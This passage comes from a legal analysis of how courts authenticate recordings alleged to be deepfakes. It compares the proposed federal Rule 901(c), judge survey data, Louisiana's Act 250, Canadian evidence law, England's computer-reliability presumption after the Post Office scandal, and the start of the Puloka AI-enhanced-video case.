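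An experiment on warnings would need to show some mock jurors a genuine recording and others a fake one. If it used only fakes, a warning that made jurors reject everything would look like a success. The Visual Evidence Lab's report describes a related fear that jurors will come to expect proof of authenticity for every video and give little weight to real ones without it. That would hurt whichever side could not pay for an expert.

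The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute have published short reference cards for judges. Thomson Reuters says the cards set out questions about where an item came from, who has handled it and whether anyone may have altered it. Similar questions would probably help jurors more than a general warning that videos can be fake. A juror can judge whether the woman's account of how she saved the voicemail is believable, but is unlikely to be able to tell by listening whether a computer made the voice.

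## Draft Rule 901(c): the proposed federal test for alleged deepfakes

Jurors judging a recording on its own do little better than chance at telling whether it is real, yet current law leaves most of that decision to them. Since 2023 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been working on a rule that would give judges a larger role in the decision when someone has real grounds to allege a deepfake. The draft, a new Rule 901(c), is not law, and the committee has never published it for public comment. Judge Singas quoted it in her dissent in *Matter of M.S.*, the New York case about clips of alleged sexual abuse, and called its approach "eminently logical", according to a memorandum to the committee.

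### What each side would have to show

The draft in the May 2026 report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules applies when a party objects that generative AI has fabricated an item of evidence, in whole or in part. The opponent must first present evidence "sufficient to support a finding of fabrication", meaning enough for a reasonable jury to find that AI fabricated the item. Proponents already have to meet the same low standard when they show authenticity under Rule 901(a). If the opponent meets it, the judge may admit the item only if the proponent shows that it is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise, the judge applies the ordinary test under Rule 901(a).

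The draft clearly requires the opponent to make an initial showing of fakery, after which the proponent must prove authenticity. The committee has twice mixed up these roles when summarising the draft. Its May report says the opponent must prove authenticity, and the April memorandum by Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, says the proponent must make the initial showing of fakery.

At that point, a witness who recognises a voice would ordinarily no longer be enough to authenticate a recording. The woman who received the threatening voicemail can authenticate it today by testifying that she recognises her former husband's voice. According to the committee's note, such testimony meets the low standard but will not ordinarily make authenticity more likely than not, because a deepfake can fool someone who knows the speaker. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 federal civil case in Virginia,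 the defendant said that a recorded phone call was a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and accepted the recording because a witness who knew the defendant's voice identified it. Capra told the committee that its draft would change that result.

The committee's reason does not apply to every witness. Suppose the woman had instead used her phone to record her former husband threatening her in her kitchen. She would know whether he was there and what he said, so a voice clone could not have fooled her. The dispute would be about her honesty, which juries usually judge. Under the draft, the judge would have to decide before trial whether to believe her, and would exclude the recording if the judge did not. The word "ordinarily" leaves room to treat a witness to the event differently from a witness who only recognises a voice, but the note would be better if it stated that distinction.

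The draft also covers items that need no live witness under Rule 902, such as newspapers and certified copies. A technician's certificate that the copied voicemail matches the original would not meet the higher standard, because it does not show whether the original was a cloned voice. Even if the proponent meets the standard, the opponent can still challenge the recording, and the jury decides how much to believe it.

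### Notice and the meaning of "generative AI"

A party who plans to present evidence of fabrication must give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court orders otherwise. The committee wants judges to settle these disputes before the jury arrives. Timing also matters in federal prosecutions because the government can appeal a pretrial order excluding evidence, but generally not one made after the jury has been sworn. At its meeting on 7 May, the committee simplified the wording so that notice would go to all other parties, including co-defendants, and would not have to be in writing.

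Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, predicted that judges would routinely excuse criminal defendants from giving notice because notice would reveal their strategy. She may be right, but judges would have good legal authority to enforce the duty. Federal defendants must already give notice of an alibi if the government asks. The Supreme Court upheld a similar state rule in *Williams v. Florida* (1970), and in *Wardius v. Oregon* (1973) it required such duties to apply to both sides. The draft's duty meets that requirement because it binds whichever party alleges the deepfake.

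The draft defines generative AI as a computer system that imitates the structure and characteristics of its input data to create synthetic content. The definition comes from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. One committee member said he could not tell what the definition was meant to cover.

The committee chose "generative AI" over "AI" partly on the advice of Rebecca Delfino, the law professor who has proposed rules on who pays for authenticity disputes. She argued that the broader term would invite challenges to genuine material, such as security footage sharpened with software or a transcript made by speech recognition. Capra added that other fakes are easier to detect.

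The draft rule's limit to generative AI is questionable. In the Pikesville case, one of the two analysts concluded that someone had spliced the fake together from several recordings. A defendant with only that opinion might not be able to use the rule, although his evidence of fabrication would be just as strong. The innocent person in the Texas informant case could not have used it either without evidence of AI, and nobody has shown which tools the informant used. The committee has asked for advice on extending the rule to all AI, but that would not help with a splice made by hand. A rule covering any digital fabrication, but not ordinary enhancement, would fit the problem better.

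### A recorded threat offered by the prosecution

If prosecutors offer the voicemail and the woman identifies the voice, the judge will almost certainly admit it under current law. The former husband could keep it out only by presenting evidence so strong that no reasonable jury could find the message genuine, or by persuading the judge that another rule excludes it.

Under the draft, a lawyer's remark that AI could have made the message would still not be enough to challenge it. But if a qualified examiner found signs of synthesis, the prosecution would have to persuade the judge that the message was probably real. It could do that with the phone company's log of the call, the original file or evidence of where his phone was that evening. Prosecutors can often get such records when a call really took place, so most genuine voicemails should still be admitted. Recordings that reached the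 victim through an app, or that have lost their file history, would be at greater risk of exclusion.

The draft does not settle what happens if the defendant has no examiner and only swears that he never left the message. The committee's note rules out "a broad claim of 'deepfake'", but a sworn denial is evidence, and a judge who asks only what a reasonable jury could find does not usually decide whether a witness is lying. Jurors who believed him but thought the voice sounded exactly like his could conclude that someone had cloned it, so his denial alone would be enough to trigger the higher standard. If the defendant in *State v. Amyda* had testified that way, prosecutors would have had to convince the judge that the video was probably genuine, with no recording device, no file history and a victim who had been asleep.

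A reasonable compromise would require a specific denial and some circumstance that makes fabrication plausible, such as a dispute with someone who had many recordings of the defendant's voice. That would still exclude some innocent defendants who have no idea who cloned their voices or why.

### A recorded threat offered by the defence

Suppose the former husband also offers a voice message as evidence. In it, the woman seems to threaten to have him jailed on false charges unless he gives up custody of their son. She says she never sent it. He wants the jury to hear it because it would suggest she had a motive to lie about the voicemail.

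Under current law, a defendant can authenticate a voice message by testifying that he received it and recognises the complainant's voice. The prosecution can call her to deny sending it and can argue that the voice is cloned, but the jury will probably still hear the message. A convincing fake could destroy the credibility of a woman who has told the truth.

If a defendant offered a voice message that the victim said was fake, the prosecution would be the opponent under the draft. It could offer her sworn denial, an examiner's report or records showing that her phone sent nothing at that time. The defendant would then have to show that the message was more likely than not genuine. The draft would therefore protect a victim whose voice someone had cloned, especially if judges accepted a specific sworn denial as enough to start the inquiry. A strict view of denials would hurt her as well as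 innocent defendants.

But the higher standard is harder on defendants than on the prosecution. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the woman's message is genuine, and that it would clear him if it were. A juror with the same view would have a reasonable doubt and should acquit, but under the draft the judge would exclude the message. The Supreme Court has held, in cases such as *Holmes v. South Carolina* (2006), that evidence rules may not arbitrarily prevent a defendant from presenting a complete defence. Many rules already make defendants prove facts by a preponderance before the jury may hear their evidence, so courts would probably uphold the draft in general, but an innocent man who had lost the original file would have a strong argument for an exception.

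Money makes this difference larger. A poor defendant who opposes a fake would be no worse off under the draft than he is today, because current law gives him almost no way to keep a recording out, but he would gain little from a rule that first requires evidence he cannot afford. If he offers a genuine recording himself, he could be worse off, because the prosecution can send the file to a police laboratory and he may have no way to answer the result. The draft does not fund his reply.

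The committee discussed a similar case at its May meeting. One member imagined a defendant who plays a deepfake of a cooperating witness that the government has never seen before. She thought the draft would create an imbalance between prosecution and defence. When Capra asked what would happen under existing law, she agreed that the jury would hear the video. Another member pointed out that the draft would give the government more information and the benefit of the higher standard. The government could still be surprised, however. A federal defendant must let it inspect recordings he plans to use in his own case only if he first asked to see the government's, and that duty does not cover a recording he uses solely to contradict a witness. A judge would then have to interrupt the trial to apply the rule.

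### Rival proposals

Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, the researcher who warned against making jurors cynical, proposed their own Rule 901(c) before the committee wrote its draft. In their first version, the opponent would have to show that electronic evidence was more likely than not fabricated or altered. The judge could then admit the evidence only if its value as proof outweighed its prejudicial effect on the opponent. According to EDRM's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence*, Capra disliked this proposal, as he had another of theirs.

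The balancing test is the weak part of the draft rule. A death threat in the defendant's own voice is powerful proof if it is real and badly prejudicial if it is fake, so a judge cannot weigh one against the other without again asking whether it is real. Under this test, a judge could also admit a recording after finding it was probably fabricated.

The proposals also differ in which side loses when nobody can tell whether the evidence is genuine. The table covers a case in which the party opposing the voicemail has offered enough evidence to start an inquiry under the draft rule, a reasonable jury could still find the voicemail genuine, and no other rule keeps it out.

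| Chance, in the judge's view, that the voicemail is genuine | Current law | Committee's draft | Grimm and Grossman's first proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| 50% | Admit | Exclude | Admit |
| 30% | Admit | Exclude | Admit only if its value as proof outweighs the prejudice |

The middle row may be the most important. Detection tools often fail on new kinds of fake, so judges will sometimes be unable to tell, even after a hearing, whether a recording is genuine. The draft would then exclude it, which protects an innocent defendant if the recording is fake but deprives a real victim of her proof if it is genuine.

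Delfino has proposed a larger change, under which the judge alone would decide whether an item is authentic and would instruct the jury to accept that decision. This would help victims, because lawyers could no longer dismiss a genuine recording as a fake in front of jurors. In a criminal trial, however, the recording may itself be the alleged crime, as with the voicemail. If the judge told jurors that it was authentic, they would have little left to decide about whether the former husband had made the threat. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the jury must decide every element of an offence. The committee's draft avoids this difficulty because the judge's ruling controls only whether jurors hear the recording.

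Edward Cheng, an evidence scholar, would not add a new rule. He argues that people have trusted recordings because good forgeries were hard to make. As forgery becomes easy, jurors will trust recordings less and rely on the witness who presents them. He points out that evidence law has no special rules for other things that jurors misjudge, such as eyewitness identifications. Capra replied that jurors would be fooled for a long time before they adjusted, and that a general loss of trust would lead them to doubt genuine and fake videos alike. Cheng's approach works fairly well for the kitchen recording, where the jury can judge the woman who made it. It helps much less when no honest witness saw the event, as in *Amyda*.

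Capra also argues that judges will be better than jurors at finding deepfakes because they will see more of them. There is little evidence for this so far. Legal training gave no advantage in the experiment with 1,783 adults, and nearly all federal judges who answered a recent survey had never dealt with a deepfake challenge. Judges do have more time, and on a preponderance question they can consider evidence that jurors may not hear. The draft would help mainly by making the proponent look for call logs and original files, which would help even a judge who is bad at spotting fakes.

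### What federal judges said in the survey

The Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal judges because the committee wanted to know whether it needed a rule. On 15 January 2026 the Center invited all district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, and those of two specialised courts, and by 30 January it had 931 responses, a rate of 45%. Fifteen judges had encountered a deepfake challenge. During 2024 and 2025, ten of them had seen a single challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four. Thirteen of the 15 were district or magistrate judges, and nine of these had seen such challenges only in civil cases.

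The Center also asked judges whether they would require the challenger to make some showing before they looked into the claim. Of the 905 judges who answered and had no experience of such a challenge, 745 said they would. The Center sorted the 679 written descriptions of that showing by the minimum each judge would accept.

| Least the judge would accept | Judges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit | 283 | 42% |
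| An argument giving a reason for suspicion | 240 | 35% |
| Expert evidence | 22 | 3% |
| Sworn testimony | 17 | 3% |
| More information from the proponent instead | 26 | 4% |
| Depends on the case | 41 | 6% |
| Unsure | 36 | 5% |
| Other | 14 | 2% |

About 44% of the judges who answered would look into at least some challenges that the draft would stop at the start. The draft requires evidence, but 240 judges would accept a reasoned argument and another 160 would require no initial showing at all. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* therefore overstates the agreement when it interprets these answers as close to the draft. The answers do suggest that few judges would insist on an expert, which would help poor defendants. Judges who had dealt with a challenge were more evenly split. Nine had required no initial showing and eight had required one, including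 two who wanted expert evidence. These numbers are too small to support conclusions, and the 17 include two judges who had skipped the question about whether they had met a challenge.

Judges who had not faced a deepfake challenge favoured amending the rules by 487 to 402, while those who had faced one opposed it by 10 to 5. This might mean the existing rules work, or that the challenges so far have been easy. The survey did not include state judges, who hear most prosecutions for domestic violence and sexual assault.

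### Unfounded claims in front of a jury

The draft would govern admissibility, so it would not stop a lawyer from telling jurors that nobody can trust a recording any more. The committee's note relies on existing law to prevent that, citing *United States v. Peterson* (2019) on evidence and *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021) on argument.

In both cases, no evidence supported the claim. *Peterson* concerned a general demonstration of how to fake text messages, and *Lee* concerned a lawyer's remark that videos were "manufactured". A demonstration tied to the messages in Peterson's own case might have been treated differently.

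Judges do not always apply these limits. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a defendant claimed that AI had altered wiretap recordings and asked to inspect the original equipment. The judge refused because the government would be able to authenticate the recordings, but let the defendant make his argument to the jury. Capra thought this less than ideal because a rule like the draft is meant to keep unsupported claims of manipulation away from jurors. Amyda's lawyers also told the jury, without supporting evidence, that the video was fake.

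Limits on argument need more care in a criminal case than in a civil suit like *Lee*, because the prosecution has the burden of proof and the defendant may stay silent. A defence lawyer must be able to say that nobody has shown where a file came from, even without evidence of a deepfake, but should need some basis for accusing the complainant of making it with AI. The defendant's testimony that he never said the words would probably supply one. A strict rule therefore puts some pressure on him to testify, and an innocent man with old convictions may have good reasons not to, since prosecutors can sometimes use those convictions to attack his credibility.

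### Whether to wait

The committee decided in 2025 not to publish the draft but to keep it ready in case problems arose, according to the UIC Law Library. It kept to that position in May 2026. Its main reason was that few courts had faced the issue. Some members also doubted that litigants would often offer deepfakes, because doing so is a crime. The Justice Department argued that courts have handled edited photographs for years and that the existing rules are enough.

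*DeMissie v. Ford*, a 2026 federal case in Nevada, gives some support to that view. A man suing over a confrontation with casino security claimed that someone had inserted deepfake speech into the footage, citing a 2.44-second jolt in the video. The police and the casino's owner submitted sworn statements, including one from a forensic analyst, that the files were in their original form. The judge watched the footage, found no sign of alteration and rejected the claim. Capra thought the case involved a lot of effort over a weak allegation, some of which a clear threshold might have saved. But the man had pointed to a specific jolt, and a judge applying the draft rule might still have had to examine it.

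The argument for adopting the draft is that current law sends a recording to the jury even when the defendant has real evidence that it is fake, as long as reasonable jurors could disagree. Capra once wrote that the draft would have little use because he had found no reported cases, but by April 2026 he had withdrawn that view and listed several. Five of the public comments on proposed Rule 707, which covers findings openly produced by AI, also asked for a deepfake rule. One came from Melissa Sims, a Florida woman whom police arrested over texts she says she never sent. Nobody has shown that AI made the texts, and the draft would not have prevented her arrest because the rules of evidence do not govern arrests.

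Capra's best argument was that publishing the rule would save time without committing the committee to it. If the committee had approved publication in May 2026, the rule could have taken effect on 1 December 2028 at the earliest, and the committee could still have withdrawn it after the comment period if deepfakes had not become a problem. Instead, the committee agreed to consult technologists and lawyers in the autumn, which Overley (2026) described as a dramatic delay in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*. On the same timetable, approval in spring 2027 would mean the rule took effect in December 2029. Having a draft ready saves the time needed to write it, but does not shorten the two and a half years between approval for publication and the rule taking effect.

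### The October 2026 symposium

The committee asked its October guests whether it needs the deepfake rule now, later or never, and whether the rule should cover all AI. OpenAI warned that there may never be a scientific test that exposes every fake, which supports both sides of the debate. Without a reliable test, jurors would need more protection from convincing fakes, but judges would also have to apply the draft rule without one.

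The symposium does not seem to have brought a rule closer. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI, and says that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. If they shelve it, federal judges will keep applying the low standard even to recordings that a defendant has good reason to call fake. State courts can act on their own, and the New York majority in *M.S.* has already asked more of proponents than the federal draft would, since nobody in that case had offered evidence of a deepfake.

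### The pending amendment to Rule 104

In May the committee voted unanimously to publish a different change, a set of amendments to Rule 104, which governs how judges decide preliminary questions of fact. The public can comment until February 2027. A new sentence in Rule 104(a) would state that the proponent must establish such facts by a preponderance of the evidence "unless otherwise provided in these rules". The Supreme Court has required that standard since 1987, but some courts have treated questions of admissibility as questions of weight for the jury.

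The exception is important for recordings because Rule 901(a) does provide otherwise, requiring only evidence sufficient to support a finding of authenticity. Without the exception, the new sentence could have required parties to prove every photograph, letter and voicemail authentic by a preponderance of the evidence, even if no one had called it a fake. The woman who received the voicemail can still authenticate it by recognising the voice.

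The amendment would change Rule 104(b) more. The rule now covers evidence whose relevance depends on another fact. A threat, for example, can show that a woman was afraid only if she heard it. Courts have long treated authenticity as a question of this kind, since a voicemail proves nothing against the former husband unless he left it. The amendment would drop the separate category and require judges to decide, for all evidence, whether a jury could reasonably find it relevant. The judge could consider the item itself, other evidence, and "common knowledge and experience".

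The committee calls the old rule's phrase about proof "sufficient to support a finding" confusing, but nearly the same words would remain in Rule 901(a) and draft Rule 901(c). Lawyers may therefore dispute which approach governs a challenged recording. A defendant might argue that it is now common knowledge that anyone can easily clone a voice. That argument should rarely keep a recording out, because a jury that knows about cloning can still reasonably believe a witness who says the recording is real. The committee could prevent the argument by stating in its note that the amendment does not change authentication.

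## Louisiana, Canada and England: other rules for doubtful digital evidence

The federal draft would make the party offering evidence prove more once the opponent had real evidence of fabrication. Louisiana has instead made lawyers responsible for checking the evidence they offer. Canadian judges apply their general law of evidence, and English courts presume that computers work properly. The woman's kitchen recording of her former husband's threat can be used to compare these rules, if we suppose that it is a video, that prosecutors offer it and that he says AI made it.

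### Louisiana's duty on lawyers

Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 250* (2025) rewrote parts of the state's Code of Civil Procedure. The changes took effect on 1 August 2025, according to the bill history, Louisiana Legislature's *HB178* (2025). An attorney must now "exercise reasonable diligence to verify the authenticity of evidence" before offering it to a court. An attorney violates the Code by offering an item without disclosing that it is false or artificially manipulated, if reasonable diligence would have revealed this. The judge can punish the attorney for contempt of court, and professional discipline may follow.

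The professional rules in most American states forbid lawyers to offer evidence they know to be false. A lawyer who doubted a client's video and asked no questions could often stay within those rules, but could now be in contempt in Louisiana.

The Act doesn't list the checks a lawyer must make. A lawyer with a phone video would be sensible to ask the client when and how she filmed it, get the original file instead of a forwarded copy, and look at the recorded date and device. Reasonable diligence can hardly require a forensic report on every exhibit, since examiners are expensive and detectors often fail. It is less clear how much more a lawyer must do when something looks odd, such as a video dated to a day when the client was abroad, and Louisiana's courts will have to decide that case by case.

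A party with "reasonable suspicion" that an opponent's exhibit is falsified must say so at a pretrial conference or a pretrial hearing on admissibility. Reasonable suspicion is easier to show than the evidence of fabrication that draft federal Rule 901(c) would require, but raising it achieves less. The Act does not specify who must then prove what, so the judge presumably applies the ordinary authentication test. It also does not specify whether a party who waits until trial loses the objection. The duty does not apply to demonstrative exhibits, such as an animation that a lawyer uses to illustrate testimony.

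The Act is better drafted than the federal proposal in one respect, because it covers evidence altered "by any means", which would include a splice made by hand. Read literally, it would also cover a brightened photograph, but disclosing the edit should satisfy the Act.

The Act relies mainly on the threat of punishing lawyers, and the plaintiffs in *Mendones* had no lawyer. It also requires any party who knows, or has reason to know, that its own exhibit is falsified to disclose this, but the disclosure must follow the article on attorneys, which leaves the penalty for anyone else unclear. A lawyer who makes reasonable checks and is still deceived has complied, and nothing in the Act would exclude the fake.

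The Act also does not govern criminal trials. The Code of Civil Procedure covers civil cases, and the provision on pretrial conferences is expressly limited to them. If the woman hired a lawyer to seek a civil protection order, the lawyer would have to check the kitchen video first. The Act would not require a prosecutor to do the same before offering the file at the former husband's trial, although the constitutional ban on knowingly using false evidence would still apply.

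Legislators should extend the duty to prosecutors, who have investigators and can obtain phone records. In the Texas informant case, a prosecutor with a duty to check might have asked how the informant made the recording before taking it to a grand jury. In civil cases, the duty could both help and harm victims. A cautious lawyer might decline to file a genuine video because its history is incomplete, and a woman who cannot get the police to act may have no other way to use it.

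Utah has legislated on a different problem. Its new Rule 707, on machine-generated evidence, has the same number and subject as the proposed federal rule. Utah's rule took effect on 6 March 2026 after two-thirds of the members of each house approved it, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

### Canada's general law of evidence

As of June 2026, Canada had no single law on AI, either for criminal cases or in general, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas Canada*. Judges use the Canada Evidence Act, which Parliament amended in 2000 to cover electronic evidence. A party offering an electronic document must produce evidence capable of supporting a finding that the document is what it purports to be. This test is close to the American one, which is also low.

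The Act also replaces the best-evidence rule for electronic documents. Instead of producing an original, a party can show that the system that recorded or stored the document was reliable. Courts presume the system was reliable if there is evidence that the device was working properly and no evidence to the contrary.

Kelly Friedman, a litigator who specialises in electronic evidence, says many deepfakes can easily meet this standard (Mach, 2026). She is right about the presumption, because a phone that stores a fabricated video is still working properly. Proof that the phone works is therefore not evidence that the events in the video took place.

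Canadian case law on video deals with the contents of the recording. In *R. v. Nikolovski* (1996), the Supreme Court of Canada said that a videotape is admissible once a party establishes that it shows the crime scene and has not been altered. Alberta's Court of Appeal relaxed this in *R. v. Bulldog* (2015), holding that prosecutors need not disprove alteration if other evidence shows that the recording is a substantially accurate and fair depiction. The woman who filmed her former husband can give that evidence herself.

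*R. v. Medow* (2025) shows how a judge can take deepfakes seriously without accepting every claim about them. According to CANTECH Law's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026), the charges included impersonating a police officer, obstructing an officer and assaulting an officer causing bodily harm. They arose from the defendant's encounter with an officer who had stopped another motorist. The officer's body and car cameras recorded the encounter, and the defendant questioned whether the recordings were authentic.

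Justice Brock Jones of the Ontario Court of Justice took judicial notice that technology capable of producing realistic deepfakes is now widespread, meaning he accepted this fact as too well known to need proof. The International Bar Association's *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* reports that he called deepfakes a potentially serious concern for the justice system. However, he declined to infer that anyone had altered the video in the case to incriminate the defendant.

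The Iowa Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *State v. Amyda*, but the evidence in *Medow* was much easier to check because two cameras had filmed the encounter and the officer could describe it.

In guidance issued in 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council, a body of senior judges, cites *Medow* and tells judges to apply existing law both to fabricated evidence and to false claims that genuine evidence is fabricated. The Council's earlier guidelines (Canadian Judicial Council, 2024) concern judges' own use of AI and aim to stop them from delegating decisions to it. A judge who ran a disputed video through a detector and simply adopted the result would come very close to delegating the decision.

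In Canada, as in England, judges sitting without a jury decide most criminal cases. The same judge decides whether the kitchen video is admissible and how much to believe it, so a low test for admission matters less than it does before an American jury.

The former husband is also helped by *R. v. W.(D.)* (1991), a Supreme Court of Canada decision on how to treat a defendant who testifies. If he swears that he never made the threat, the judge must acquit him if the judge believes the denial, or does not believe it but is still left with a reasonable doubt. A sworn denial can therefore help him without an expert, whereas nobody knows whether it would be enough to trigger the higher standard in the federal draft. This protects a defendant who cannot afford an expert, but a guilty defendant can use it too, and the woman's testimony then has to overcome his.

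Few Canadian courts have had to deal with alleged deepfakes. Emily Hazlett, a class-action defence lawyer, told Mach that most of the cases so far have been criminal ones in which the accused dismissed credible evidence as fabricated. The reported cases therefore mainly show how judges treat weak claims of fabrication. Hazlett warned against taking "false comfort" from the small number of cases, because successful deepfakes go undetected.

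### England's presumption and the Post Office prosecutions

Under English law, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once made a statement in a computer-produced document inadmissible without proof that the computer had been operating properly or that any fault had not affected the document. It also required proof that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the statement inaccurate.

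The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, provisionally proposed abolishing the section in 1995 and recommended doing so in 1997 (Christie, 2023). Parliament agreed, and since 2000 the courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly at the relevant time unless there is evidence that it was not. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), if a party shows that the software may have malfunctioned, whoever relies on the evidence must then prove that the software was working.

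At about the same time, the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system run by the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Faults in Horizon produced shortfalls in branch accounts when no money was missing. The Post Office prosecuted many sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, for offences such as theft and false accounting. Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 people, and Parliament passed an Act in 2024 to quash the convictions, according to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025).

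A typical case might depend on a printout showing that a branch should have held £20,000 more than it did. The prosecution did not have to prove that Horizon had calculated the figure correctly. The sub-postmaster had to find evidence that it might be wrong, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known faults. She could only say that she had not taken the money, which sounded like a lie next to the printout. Many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft conviction, so no court examined the figures in their cases.

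In the House of Lords in February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The government attributed the injustices to people's deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, the technology news site DIGIT reports, and said that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. The Court of Appeal also stressed those failures when it quashed 39 convictions in 2021.

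Both explanations seem right, because the presumption made it easy to get away with not disclosing. If the prosecution had needed to prove that Horizon worked, it would have had a reason to produce the fault records. But bringing back section 69 might not have been enough. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, allowed a store detective to testify that a shop's tills had been working properly. The Post Office could easily have found someone to say the same of Horizon. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution at the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster who was jailed for 15 months while pregnant.

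A group of lawyers and computing experts had suggested a more promising remedy in a paper that the ministry requested. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) announced the paper's publication on the website of the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London. The group wanted anyone relying on computer evidence to disclose records such as the system's log of known errors. Such a log would give a defendant far more to question than a witness's assurance that the system was fine.

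### What the government asked, and what followed

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a twelve-week call for evidence. The ministry asked whether the presumption was fit for modern prosecutions, how hard it was to rebut, and what made it hard to rebut. It also asked about countries that require someone to certify software as reliable, what should replace the presumption, and whether there were enough qualified experts. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, argued that the burden should move to the prosecution.

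The ministry proposed to limit any reform to evidence generated by software, including AI and programs such as Horizon. It would leave out material that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, digital photographs and video footage. Without that limit, prosecutors might have to prove the reliability of every phone that held a message. But the distinction is hard to apply to a suspected deepfake. The prosecution says a phone captured the kitchen video, and the defence says software generated it. The court would have to settle that dispute before it knew which rule applied.

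Nearly a year after the call closed, Lord Keen, speaking for the opposition, was still asking what it had led to, according to Parallel Parliament. Chakrabarti had by then proposed two amendments to the Victims and Courts Bill, both of which she withdrew. The first would have restored section 69. The second, in March 2026, would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

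Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. According to Parallel Parliament, he told the Lords that the minister had written to him about stricter practice abroad. French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, German courts expect systems to have passed formal tests, and India has a strict statutory process. Lord Arbuthnot argued that criminal justice in those countries still functions.

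The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, was more worried about the practical effects. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The worry is reasonable because English courts deal with large numbers of driving prosecutions that depend on devices. It is a much weaker argument against requiring proof when a defendant has given a reason to doubt the machine.

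The committee approved draft rules, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. Its agenda describes the rules as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admissibility, which come from the Criminal Justice Act 2003. For example, if a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, somebody must prove that the information was accurate. This could help when a clerk has typed in a wrong figure, but it would not expose a fault in the software. The next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made in June, did not change the part on hearsay, where the draft rules belong.

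The Post Office is opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier system that ran from floppy disks. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish told the Lords that fewer than 30 cases involve Capture, and that the defendant in one has died while her elderly husband still waits for a ruling. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone harmed by a faulty system could make their case without proper access to it, a question that draft rules about conditions of admissibility do not address.

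### The kitchen video in an English court

The presumption does little to help the prosecution with the kitchen video, because it covers only whether the phone was working, which the former husband does not dispute. English judges separately require evidence of a recording's origin and history that makes a prima facie case for its authenticity (*R v Robson*, 1972). The woman's account of filming him should meet this test. The judge can still exclude prosecution evidence that would make the trial unfair, under section 78 of the 1984 Act, but is unlikely to do so on a bare claim that the video is AI-generated.

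He would then have to act early. In the Crown Court, where juries sit, a defendant must serve a statement before trial setting out what he disputes, and the jury may hold it against him if he raises a new defence later. Doughty Street Chambers notes that guidance in October 2025 encouraged judges to deal with challenges to authenticity early, during case management. If he relies on legal aid, he will usually need permission in advance to pay for an expert. The barristers warn that permission will at best be delayed and may be refused. They think the risk of wrongful conviction is greatest in the magistrates' courts, which handle less serious charges quickly and have little time to examine a file.

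The table compares how the three systems would treat the recording if the woman says that she filmed the threat and the former husband has no evidence beyond his denial. The Louisiana row assumes a civil case, because the Act does not apply to his prosecution.

| System | Who must act first | What happens if nobody can tell whether the video is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | Her lawyer, by checking the video before offering it | The judge can admit it, and she must show that her account is more likely than not true |
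| Canada | The prosecution, by calling her to authenticate it | The court can admit it, but must acquit if a reasonable doubt remains about his guilt |
| England | The prosecution, by calling her; he must then dispute the video before trial | The court can admit it, but must acquit unless it is sure of his guilt |

None of these systems would exclude the video merely because its authenticity was uncertain, as the federal draft sometimes would. Canada and England instead protect the defendant at the verdict. That is better for the woman, whose testimony the court will hear alongside the video. It is riskier for an innocent man facing an English jury, because the jurors must decide whether a convincing video makes them sure of his guilt, and he may have no expert to explain why it should not.

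## State v. Puloka: an AI-enhanced video offered by the defence

In *State v. Puloka*, a triple-murder case in Washington State, the defence offered a bystander's phone video that it had sharpened with commercial AI software. Both sides agreed that the original video was genuine, but they disagreed about the sharpened version. In March 2024 Judge Leroy McCullough kept the sharpened version from the jury. This appears to be the first American criminal ruling on AI enhancement, the use of AI to sharpen or enlarge a real recording.

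On 26 September 2021, a dispute in a sports bar in Des Moines, a city south of Seattle, spilled into the parking lot, where Joshua Puloka shot and killed Antoine Matthews, Angelia Hylton and Ezra Taylor and wounded two other men. According to Kent Reporter's *SeaTac man sentenced to life in 2021 Des Moines triple murder* (2024), prosecutors said in the charging documents that Matthews swung at Puloka once, and that Puloka began firing as he fell backward and kept firing while Matthews ran away. Hylton and Taylor were bystanders. Puloka's lawyers said that he had been trying to calm things down and had fired in self-defence. The bystander's video was blurry and lasted about ten seconds, so a clearer picture of who did what, and when, could have mattered a great deal.

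### How software enlarges a picture

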